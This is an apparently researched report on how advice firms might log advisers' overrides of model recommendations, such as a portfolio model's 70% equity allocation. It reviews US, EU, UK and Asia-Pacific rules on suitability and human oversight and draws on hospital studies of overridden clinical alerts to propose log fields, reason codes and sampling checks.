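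One such exemption, PTE 2020-02, has a condition similar to a reason field in an override log. The firm must document the specific reasons why a rollover is in the investor's best interest and give those reasons to the investor. The department expected firms to consider leaving the money in the plan and to compare the fees and services of each option.

The department thus made firms justify departing from a default, but only for a decision with high stakes and an obvious conflict of interest. The exemption is therefore a good precedent for recording why an adviser replaced a model's cheap index fund with one that pays the firm more, but a poor one for requiring an explanation of a move from 70% to 45%, which may well reduce what the firm earns.

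In 2024 the department amended the exemption and widened its definition of who counts as a fiduciary. Two federal courts in Texas suspended those changes that July, before they took effect, so the 2020 exemption remained in place with its documentation condition. The department later planned to revisit its fiduciary rules, so a firm should check the current text before treating the condition as binding.

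### What SEC examiners are looking for

The SEC's (2026) examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, announced on 23 October, include advisers' fiduciary obligations and investment recommendations, along with emerging technologies such as AI. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026), examiners will review how firms monitor the AI they use to comply with Reg BI, how broker-dealers review reasonably available alternatives, and what they recommend on rollovers. Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026) lists liquidity, time horizon and exit costs among the factors that examiners expect advisory firms to reflect in their advice, and the house purchase bears on all three.

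Examiners will also compare what firms tell investors with what they do. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* quotes three tests for firms' use of AI: whether their representations are accurate, whether their controls match their disclosures, and whether their algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles. Many firms will want to tell clients that a human adviser reviews every recommendation. An override log is one of the few records that could support that claim, but it could also undermine it. If the log showed that an adviser had accepted 4,000 recommendations after spending three seconds on each, an examiner would have good reason to doubt the claim.

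So far, examiners have had to sample files. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) reports that the SEC's examiners plan to use AI, partly to detect patterns in complex datasets, but have not named tools or given dates. These tools could let them read an entire override log and find, for example, that one adviser's overrides nearly always favour the firm's own funds. A firm that keeps a log should probably check it for such patterns before examiners do.

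In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required firms to identify conflicts of interest in their use of predictive data analytics with investors, and to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interests first. Proskauer notes that the proposal would have covered even certain spreadsheets. It would have required written evaluations of the technology and its conflicts, but not a record of each adviser's response to the technology. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025 and now examines firms under their existing duties.

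### Why a firm might decline to keep a log

A firm could reasonably conclude from these rules that it owes regulators a sound recommendation, not an account of every option it turned down. In explaining Reg BI, the SEC said that a broker-dealer does not have to evaluate every possible alternative or recommend the single best one, because several may be in the customer's best interest. Morgan Stanley told the SEC that it offered retail clients about 300 mutual funds that invest in large companies. Nobody expects an adviser who recommends one of them to explain why they rejected the other 299. On this view, the model's 70% is a draft, and the firm has done its duty if 45% suits the client and the file explains why.

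That reading seems right on the text of the rules. Firms also have a practical reason to prefer it, because in a dispute the client's lawyer can use the log to show when the firm's own system proposed something cheaper or safer. A hasty reason code could do more damage than no entry. Commenters on Reg BI already feared having their choices judged in hindsight, and a list of rejected proposals makes such judgments easier.

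The comparison with 299 unchosen funds is not quite fair, however, because the model's 70% was a specific proposal for this client, from a system that the firm selected and presumably tested. The firm may also already have evidence of the departure. If it keeps output logs, as FINRA suggests, they contain the 70%, and its order records show the 45%. A lawyer who obtains both could show that the firm departed from its own model's recommendation, and the firm would have no record of the reason.

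The compromise closest to the SEC's risk-based approach is to require a written reason only when an override increases the client's risk or costs, adds a complex product, or raises the firm's pay. That would cover most of the overrides a regulator is likely to question. It would not cover the invented case, because 45% is less risky than 70%, so the firm would lose its best clue that the fact-find has no question about house purchases.

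## What European, British and Asia-Pacific rules ask about human oversight

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions overrides, unlike American securities rules. Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to override the systems' output, but the Act does not list investment advice as high-risk. Rules on suitability and data protection, most of them older than the AI Act, matter more when an adviser in Dublin changes a model's recommended equity allocation from 70% to 45%.

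### Which financial models are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk: assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. Portfolio optimisers and risk questionnaires do neither. A risk questionnaire measures how much loss a client can accept, not whether she will repay a debt. If it only adds up points, it may not count as AI under the Act.

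An advice firm could still come across high-risk systems, such as a lender's credit scoring model if the 62-year-old client in the invented case borrows against her portfolio.

Annex III also covers AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A firm that used AI to search its override log for advisers who override too often might be using a high-risk system, even though the model those advisers override is not high-risk. The problem would not arise if a compliance officer read the log without using AI.

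The duties for Annex III systems are binding law but do not apply yet. National Law Review (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). They could help classify borderline cases, but they cannot add investment advice to Annex III.

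### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

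This lets people override the model but doesn't require them to do so or to explain why they did. If advice models were high-risk, a screen that let the adviser change the model's 70% to 45% would meet this part of the article even if it had no space to record a reason.

The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This objection seems fair, because an adviser with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting may know about automation bias and still accept the model's figure, and the software provider does not control the adviser's schedule.

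Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An override log would be especially useful as evidence of authority. For example, if it showed that a manager reversed every override one adviser made, that adviser would have no real power to disagree with the model.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that firms can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. A high-risk credit scoring system could therefore comply without anything like a full override log. Its log might record the inputs, the score and the time, but not what the loan officer then did.

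### Suitability under MiFID II

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, already requires firms that give investment advice to ensure it is suitable for the client. A firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including her ability to bear losses and tolerance for risk. It must also give each retail client a suitability report that outlines the advice and explains how it meets her objectives and circumstances, including how long she wants to invest.

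Under a MiFID II delegated regulation, the firm remains responsible for the suitability assessment when an electronic system produces all or part of the recommendation. If the adviser passes on the model's 70% recommendation unchanged, the firm is still responsible for the failure to account for the house.

If the adviser recommends 45%, the report has to explain that figure but need not mention the 70%. The adviser might change the number but leave the explanation alone. If a language model's draft justified 70% by the client's long time horizon, the edited report would then recommend 45% for a reason that supports 70%, and it would omit the house. An adviser who overrides a draft report therefore needs to check the reasons as well as the figure.

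The delegated regulation also requires firms to have procedures for assessing whether equivalent products could meet the client's needs, taking account of cost and complexity. An adviser who replaces a fund the model proposed with a more expensive one therefore needs a better reason than personal preference.

### ESMA's expectations on AI

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that enforce MiFID II. Its public statement *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) is non-binding guidance on how ESMA expects firms to apply binding rules in retail investment services.

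Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues initial guidance for firms using AI in investment services* (2024) reports that the risks ESMA identified include over-reliance on AI by firms and clients, and opaque decision-making by staff. ESMA was probably thinking of staff who cannot explain a model's output, but a decision to override the model is just as opaque if the adviser gives no reason.

ESMA also expects firms to keep comprehensive records of how they use AI. According to Dillon Eustace's *ESMA issues guidance on the use of AI*, these should cover decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and any changes over time, as well as related complaints from clients. "Decision-making processes" could mean a general description of how advisers use the model, which would require a written procedure, or a record of what happened in each case, which would require something close to an override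 log. The broader wording about "all aspects of AI deployment" gives the second reading some support, but ESMA does not seem to ask explicitly for a log of overrides.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds firms in every sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

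Article 22 may apply even when an adviser makes the final decision, as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, suggests. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

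The CJEU relied on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It was also concerned that people subject to automated decisions could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic involved if the agency's score did not count as a decision. The CJEU set no percentage, and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of how to interpret "draws strongly" in practice.

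The judgment does not clearly extend to advice. The client can turn down a recommendation to hold 70% in equities, so the model's figure is probably not a decision about her under Article 22. The case for applying Article 22 is stronger when a firm acts on a model's output without giving her that choice, for instance by using a risk score to bar her from a product, or by following the model when it manages her portfolio at its own discretion.

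A log could help to show that a person really decided in such cases, provided the firm calculates a separate override rate for scores that would bar a client from a product. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model produces 1,000 risk scores in a year and advisers change 100 of them, an override rate of 10%. This overall rate suggests that advisers use their judgment. But if 40 of the scores would bar the client from a product and advisers change only one of those, the score determines the outcome in the other 39 cases, or 97.5%. Since the finding in SCHUFA concerned people with insufficient scores, a regulator would have good reason to look at the 97.5%.

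Even that figure is not conclusive, because the model may have been right all 39 times. The firm would need evidence that advisers considered each case before they agreed, such as a record of which facts they checked. If advisers had to give reasons only for overrides, the log would contain nothing about those 39 cases.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight* (2025) lists several assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong. One is that there is no automated decision-making if a human supervises the system. Others are that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. A log of overrides would show that the advisers who made them had the authority and means to do so, but it would show less about advisers who have never overridden the system.

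### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words.

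| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Binding text | GDPR Article 22 | UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D |
| Starting point | Prohibition with exceptions | Permission with safeguards, and stricter limits for sensitive data |
| Test of the human's part | Whether the decision was solely automated; a score can qualify if a third party draws strongly on it | Whether human involvement in the decision was meaningful |

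British courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it. The two tests could well give the same answer in most cases, but they emphasise different evidence. Under SCHUFA, the weight given to the score is important, so the rate at which advisers reverse adverse scores matters. The British wording focuses more on what the person did, so a firm would want to show what the adviser knew, how long they spent and whether they could change the result. The weight of the score still counts, because the British statute also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

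The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance in March 2026. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO proposes a broad definition of "decision", which could cover a risk score that a firm treats as only one step towards its advice. The decision would also have to be significant for the client. The guidance was still a draft in June, so firms should check for a final version.

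According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, meaningful involvement in an employer's decision requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. On that approach, the adviser who replaces 70% with 45% before making a recommendation is meaningfully involved, but a supervisor who samples the files a month later is not, however careful the review. Timestamps in a log would help to distinguish the adviser's change from the later review. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

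### The FCA's rules and its 2026 statements

British advisers must also follow the FCA's suitability rules, which come largely from MiFID II and have much the same effect in the invented case.

The FCA's Consumer Duty is also binding and goes further. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and monitor the outcomes they get. This affects how a firm should use its override log. If advisers keep recording house purchases that the fact-find missed, other clients who plan to buy a house may hold 70% in equities because their advisers never asked. A firm that collected these entries and ignored them would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

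The FCA has not written a separate rulebook for AI. Freshfields (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' accountability by the end of 2026. In response, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement, on 19 October.

The FCA's publication covers tools that staff use to support their decisions, including those bought from outside suppliers or embedded in other systems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). This includes most of the models that advisers use. The publication creates no new regulatory expectations, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes, and firms that give AI limited autonomy and involve people extensively may find parts of it less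 relevant.

The FCA wants human oversight to be more than a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found gaps in auditability and documentation at firms without a structured approach to testing and governance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists escalation triggers among the FCA's expectations. None of these accounts mentions an override log, but a firm could use one to trigger escalation. For example, it could refer the matter to whoever is responsible for the model once advisers have given the same reason for ten overrides in a month.

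The FCA's board had also commissioned a review of how AI might change retail finance by 2030. FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, makes recommendations and has no binding force. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) sets out its five levels of autonomy, named after the human's role:

- Operator: AI assists on request.
- Collaborator: the human and the AI plan and act together.
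- Consultant: AI leads and the human gives guidance.
- Approver: AI prepares the work and the human signs off key steps.
- Observer: AI carries out approved actions and the human monitors it.

The adviser who receives a proposed 70% is closest to an approver. An override log suits that role because the adviser gives a definite answer to a specific proposal. A collaborator who works out a portfolio with a language model over twenty exchanges may never receive a proposal to override. An observer sees actions the system is already carrying out, so the firm would need to log the observer's interventions and corrections instead.

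The Mills Review found that the existing framework "remains sound", but Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) asks what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop. The suitability rules would still apply to the firm, though it would have no adviser's reasons to produce.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The guidelines set supervisory expectations but do not have the force of statute. Firms should meet the governance expectations from 7 October 2027. Human oversight is part of the second phase, due by 7 October 2028,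 according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026).

MAS wants controls to match the risk. Basic policies are enough for uses such as drafting and proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), while credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for more robust controls. The article does not place investment advice in either group. A tool that only tidies an adviser's email to a client would seem to need far less oversight than one that adds "70% in equities" to it. Firms must also keep an inventory of their AI uses that names the people accountable for them, but this would not show a reviewer which advisers disagreed with a model.

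Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission has dealt with advice more directly. Its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models is final, though it too is regulatory guidance and not legislation. The commission treats using these models to give clients investment recommendations or advice as high-risk, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before passing it on. That check would catch a nonexistent fund or a wrong fee, but it could easily miss the problem in the invented case, because a draft recommending 70% in equities might contain no false statements and still leave out the house.

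## What an override record contains and how it is captured

None of these rules specifies the fields of an override log for financial advice, so a firm has to design its own. It can take some ideas from bank lending, but the best evidence on what goes wrong comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has long prompted doctors for a reason when they override a safety alert. Researchers have checked some of those reasons against patients' records and found that the records did not support many of them.

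### From the first screen to the final advice

The record should start when the model produces a recommendation, before the adviser sees it. The system saves the output, the client data used to produce it and the model's version number under one identifier. The firm may not be able to reconstruct these later, because someone may correct the fact-find or the vendor may update the model. The system also records when the recommendation appeared on the adviser's screen.

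The adviser then accepts, changes, rejects or replaces the recommendation. Software compares the decision with the model's output and, if they differ by enough, immediately prompts the adviser for a reason. A supervisor may have to approve some overrides at this stage. When the firm gives the client its advice, the system saves the final recommendation and locks the entry. Any later correction appears as a dated addition.

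The entry has to stay open until then because a first response is often provisional. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The trial ran at 15 American primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts, usually saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Doctors who gave these reasons were putting off the decision and might still agree with the alert. Doctors who received the alerts ordered treatment in line with them more often than doctors who did not (49.9% compared with 34.6%). A log that kept only the first click would probably count some of these cases as overrides even though the doctor later did what the alert recommended.

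### How large a change counts

For portfolios, a firm can measure the difference between the model's recommendation and the adviser's as

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ − mᵢ|

where mᵢ is the percentage that the model puts in fund i and aᵢ is the percentage that the adviser recommends. The half is there because money taken out of one fund goes into another, so the sum counts it twice.

Suppose the model's full proposal for the 62-year-old client is 70% equities, 25% bonds and 5% cash. The adviser sets aside £180,000 in cash for the house and applies the model's percentages to the rest, which gives roughly 45% equities, 16% bonds and 39% cash. The differences from the proposal are 25, 9 and 34 points, so D is 34. The adviser has moved about £170,000 of the £500,000 into cash, with about £125,000 coming from equities and £45,000 from bonds, so the fall in equities alone understates the change.

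A reasonable starting rule is to require a reason when D is 5 points or more. A move from 70% to 68% in equities, with the difference going into bonds, has a D of 2, so the system would record it without requiring a reason. The 5-point threshold is an untested proposal, so a firm should try it on a past quarter's cases to see whether it catches the changes a supervisor would want explained. On a £5 million portfolio, 5 points is £250,000, so a firm with wealthy clients may want a limit in pounds as well.

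Advisers should have to give a reason for some changes whatever their size. If an adviser replaces a fund that makes up 3% of the portfolio with a more expensive one, D is only 3, but a regulator could well ask about it. The same goes for moving a client to a different risk band. If the adviser rejects the proposal outright or recommends an annuity, there may be no second portfolio to compare, so the firm should count the case as an override.

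The firm should compare the final advice with the first output the adviser saw, even if the adviser later ran the model again. Otherwise an adviser could change the inputs, honestly or not, so that the new output matched their own advice, and would not have to give a reason.

Advisers will learn the threshold, and some may keep D just below it. The system should therefore save D for every recommendation, even when it is below 5, so that a reviewer can spot an adviser with a suspicious number of values just under 5.

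Edited text needs a different rule, because any change of substance to a drafted report is an override, even if only a few words change. Software can list the products, amounts, percentages, dates, charges and risk levels in the draft and the final version, and flag any that differ. It detects new reasons for the advice less reliably, so the adviser should have a box to tick when adding one.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), a study of a hospital emergency department, used rules of this sort, with a separate rule for each type of alert. A dose alert counted as overridden if the physician left the dose and the number of days unchanged, and a drug-interaction alert counted as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs. A doctor and a nurse then judged 20 alerts of each type by hand, which gave the researchers a standard for checking the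 rules. An advice firm could have two people classify a sample of edited reports in the same way.

### The fields and a completed entry

The table gives a full set of fields, with the entry for the invented case.

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the 62-year-old client |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation identifier | Links the entry to the client's file and to any earlier or later runs | R-01847, first run |
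| Model version | Lets the firm find other advice from the same version if it proves faulty | Portfolio model 4.2 |
| Client data the model used | Shows what was missing or wrong | Fact-find of 24 February 2026: aged 62, £500,000, risk band 6 of 10, no planned withdrawals |
| Output shown | Preserves the figure that the adviser responded to | 70% equities, 25% bonds, 5% cash |
| Adviser's decision | Separates a change from a rejection or a substitution | Change, to 45% equities, 16% bonds, 39% cash |
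| Difference | Shows the size and direction of the override | D = 34 points; equities down 25 |
| Reason code | Lets the firm count similar cases | Missing client fact |
| Free text | Gives the particulars that a code leaves out | "Buying a house in 18 months, needs about £180,000. Kept that in cash and used the model's mix for the rest." |
| New evidence | Lets a reviewer check the reason | Meeting recording at 14:22; fact-find corrected at 15:40 |
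| Approver | Shows who allowed the override, if the firm requires approval | Not required, as risk and charges do not rise |
| Times | Show whether the reason came before or after the advice | 10 March 2026: output shown 09:10, decision 14:41, reason 14:43. 12 March: advice sent 11:05 |

The adviser has to choose a code, write two sentences and point to the evidence. Software can fill in nearly everything else from systems the adviser already uses.

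The free text and the evidence are worth keeping apart because the free text is the adviser's account of the decision, while the recording exists whatever the adviser says about it. The times matter for a similar reason. Here the client mentioned the house 19 minutes before the adviser settled on 45%, and the reason was on file two days before the advice went out.

The evidence field also records that someone corrected the fact-find. Without that correction, the model could well propose 70% again at the next review. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, found this problem in a hospital's intensive care units in 2016. They examined 48 allergy alerts that doctors had overridden as inaccurate, and judged that the doctors were right in 40. But staff changed only one of the allergy records behind the alerts during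 the patients' stay, so the rest could go on producing the same alert.

### Reason codes for advice

Six reason codes cover most of what an advice firm needs. They are more specific than the OCC's three grounds for overriding a credit score (policy, information and intuition), and each requires a different response from the firm.

| Code | When to use it | What the firm does next |
|---|---|---|
| Missing client fact | The model lacked a fact about the client or had it wrong | Corrects the fact-find, and adds a question if the same fact keeps coming up |
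| Client preference | The client understood the proposal and wanted something else | Checks that the file contains the client's wishes and any warning |
| Product unavailable | The client cannot buy the product, perhaps because the fund has closed | Updates the model's product list |
| Suspected model error | The client data were right but the output looks wrong | Sends the case to whoever maintains the model |
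| Firm policy | A written rule of the firm requires something different | Cites the rule and considers building it into the model |
| Professional judgment | The adviser weighed the same facts differently | Has a supervisor read the free text |

Advisers will sometimes disagree about which code applies. The house purchase, for example, could be coded as a missing fact, a client preference or a failure of the model. One way to settle the question is to add the purchase to the model's inputs and rerun it. If the model returns close to 45%, the missing fact explains the override. If it still returns 70%, either the model handles house purchases badly or the adviser had another reason. The test also makes "missing client fact" harder to misuse, because an adviser who prefers 45% for everyone would have to name a fact that changes the output.

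"Client preference" is harder to check, since an adviser can talk a client into a preference. The free text should record what the client said, as close to word for word as possible.

FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, an undated series by the credit-scoring company, advises lenders to give every override a code and to avoid vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Specific codes are useful to advice firms too. Suppose a firm records 60 overrides in a year, of which 30 are for missing client facts, 12 for client preferences and 18 for other reasons. It can see that better questions in the fact-find might prevent up to half of them. If it had merged the first two codes into "client circumstances", it would see 42 entries and could not tell which came from gaps in the fact-find and which from preferences, such as a dislike of shares. Someone would have to reread the free-text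 notes to separate them, and advisers might not have written any.

In an extreme case, two Saudi hospitals required doctors to select an option from a menu of reasons each time they overrode a medication alert, yet about four-fifths of the entries contained no reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted the reasons recorded for 4.2 million overrides between 2015 and 2017. The most common entry, at 43%, was "Physician Approved Override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Another 38% were "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was itself an option on the menu.

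### What happened when hospitals asked for reasons

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug they order may interact with another drug or conflicts with an allergy on the patient's record. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and many hospitals require the doctor to pick a reason for overriding. Override rates are usually very high. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that doctors overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts collected from ten American sites in 2016. Newer figures for ordinary alerts are no lower. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

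Alerts that draw on something specific to the patient can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers painkiller alerts based on patients' genes from 2020 to 2024. Prescribers overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts, or 37%.

These rates are a poor forecast for advice firms. The doctor has already chosen a drug when an alert appears, so overriding the alert means carrying on as planned. An adviser often sees the model's 70% before settling on a figure, so accepting it is easier. The evidence on the quality of reasons applies better to advice firms, because in both jobs a busy professional has to pick something from a list before continuing.

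The most useful check of override reasons against patient records, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), is now quite old. It used alerts from 36 American primary care practices between 2009 and 2011, when doctors overrode 60.2% of drug interaction alerts. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, then read those patients' records to see whether the prescriber had done what they said they would do when giving the reason. Rehr's later study instead examined whether overrides with the reason "Inaccurate warning" were justified.

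| Stated reason | What reviewers looked for | Confirmed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | A test ordered in time, such as within two weeks for digoxin | 43 of 121 (36%) | Slight and colleagues |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The dose change, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) | Slight and colleagues |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) | Slight and colleagues |
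| Inaccurate warning | Grounds for overriding the alert | 61 of 93 (66%) | Rehr and colleagues |

The first three figures come from the heaviest overriders, so typical doctors may have done better. Still, the promise to monitor was both the most common reason and the least reliable. Many of these doctors may have meant to order the test and forgotten, even though the software let them order follow-up tests when they overrode the alert. An advice firm should not include promises among its reason codes. If an adviser writes "will review in six months", the system should put the review in the diary.

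In the Rehr figures, doctors used the code "Inaccurate warning" for only 1% of overrides, apparently with some care, and it led the researchers to real faults in the dose and allergy alerts. But in all 15 drug-interaction cases, the reviewers thought the alert was right and the doctor wrong. An advice firm should therefore investigate entries coded as suspected model error, but shouldn't adjust the model on the basis of the code alone. At this hospital, doctors who chose any code also couldn't add a comment, even when they were reporting a fault.

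A short list of reason codes helps, but it does not guarantee that people will give a reason. The ten sites in Wright's study offered between 3 and 100 codes, and the site with 100 recorded a reason for only about 12% of overrides. Two sites offered three codes each and did not require anyone to choose one. One recorded reasons for 8% of overrides and the other for 82%, so something other than the length of the list must explain the difference.

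Requiring a reason for each override doesn't guarantee a true one. Many of the sites used one list of reasons for every kind of alert, and prescribers gave an irrelevant reason for overriding a drug interaction alert, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times, or about 4% of all recorded reasons. The share of wrong reasons was probably higher, because someone who picks at random will often choose one that looks relevant. An advice firm that uses one list for portfolios, risk scores and drafted reports could create the same problem.

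The recent Alabama study suggests that the list of override reasons can hide the main one. In 70% of the allergy alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the hospital had given it after recording the allergy. Many of these patients presumably tolerated it, though earlier use doesn't prove that. Masud and colleagues list nine reasons, none of which mentions earlier tolerance. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43%, while incorrect allergy information was the reason in only 0.4%. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

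Free text also has problems. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "Gjgfh". The useful comments included one about a patient struggling with refills due at different times, which no code would have captured. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, used comments of this kind to look for malfunctioning alert rules. Even a sincere reason may be unclear to the next reader. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, describe prescribers' reasons as frequently ambiguous to the pharmacists who review orders.

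Firms should still ask advisers for their reasons. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers could not decide whether some responses were appropriate because the system had collected no reasons. The evidence from hospitals supports asking less often and checking some of the answers. A supervisor could take ten override entries a month and look for the fact each one cites in the meeting recording or the client's file. This would give the firm a rough measure of how far it can trust the other entries.

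### Why acceptances belong in the log

If a firm logs only overrides, it can't calculate an override rate. Suppose that in one quarter, one adviser overrides 30 of 600 recommendations and another overrides 10 of 40. The second adviser's rate is 25%, compared with 5% for the first, but the log would show only that the first had more overrides. The system should create an entry for every recommendation it shows, with the response left blank if there is none. This takes advisers no time, because the software can record an acceptance or a lack of response without asking them anything.

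Asking for reasons only on overrides creates a harder problem. Accepting takes one click, while overriding takes a code, some typing and perhaps a supervisor's approval. An adviser who is unsure about the 70% and has another client waiting has a reason to accept it that is unrelated to the current client.

The kidney disease trial offers some evidence, though not about financial advice, of how people respond when one option takes more effort than another. Doctors had to pick a reason from a short list to override an alert, but could postpone it to the next visit without giving one. They postponed 182 alerts (14.6%), 18 of them more than once. Samal and colleagues suggest that doctors may have done this to avoid giving a reason, though they may simply have been busy. Doctors overrode about four times as many alerts with a reason as they postponed, so having to pick one did not deter most of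 them.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study of a specialist hospital, found a larger difference. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the effort needed to override. It still suggests that how strongly software discourages overrides can matter a great deal, and a firm that requires a form for every override is pushing its advisers towards the model.

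A recommendation can also be too easy to accept. The kidney disease alert came with its recommended orders already ticked. The researchers reviewed eight drug orders that doctors had later cancelled as errors, and in four cases the patient had pointed out the mistake. This is a small sample, but an advice firm loses little by leaving every option unticked until the adviser chooses.

### Ways to even up the effort

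The simplest remedy is to ask for a brief reason for some acceptances. If a model makes 1,000 recommendations in a year and advisers override 60, asking about a random tenth of the other 940 adds 94 questions. If advisers were asked about all 940, they would soon answer by habit, as the Alabama physicians did. The question should be about the client, because "Which fact about this client did you check?" is harder to answer automatically than "Do you agree with the model?" An adviser who replied "no large withdrawals planned" would have had to think about the client's need for cash.

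Asking advisers to explain a sample of their acceptances improves the evidence more than it evens out the effort of accepting and overriding. If explaining an override takes 30 seconds and the firm asks about one acceptance in ten, explaining an acceptance would have to take five minutes to make the average effort equal, which no firm would want. The firm would do better to make overriding less work and to ask the same short question about every recommendation where a mistake would be expensive, whether or not the adviser accepts it. Having to answer might also make advisers more careful, a possibility that experiments on accountability have explored.

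A second approach is for the adviser to record a view before seeing the model's output. This could simply be a range for equities, entered after reading the fact-find. In the invented case, a careful adviser who had not yet heard about the house might have entered 65% to 75%. The log would then show that the adviser roughly agreed with the model in the morning and lowered the figure after the meeting. An adviser who puts every client in 45% equities would have entered 45% in the morning. This is the best way to tell the two advisers apart because it does not depend on either of them describing their motives honestly.

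Recording the adviser's own figure before they see the model's also makes acceptances more informative. If an adviser writes 50%, sees the model's 70% and recommends 70%, the record shows that they changed their mind. An ordinary log would not distinguish them from an adviser who had thought 70% all along. The change may be for the better, but a reviewer can at least ask what prompted it.

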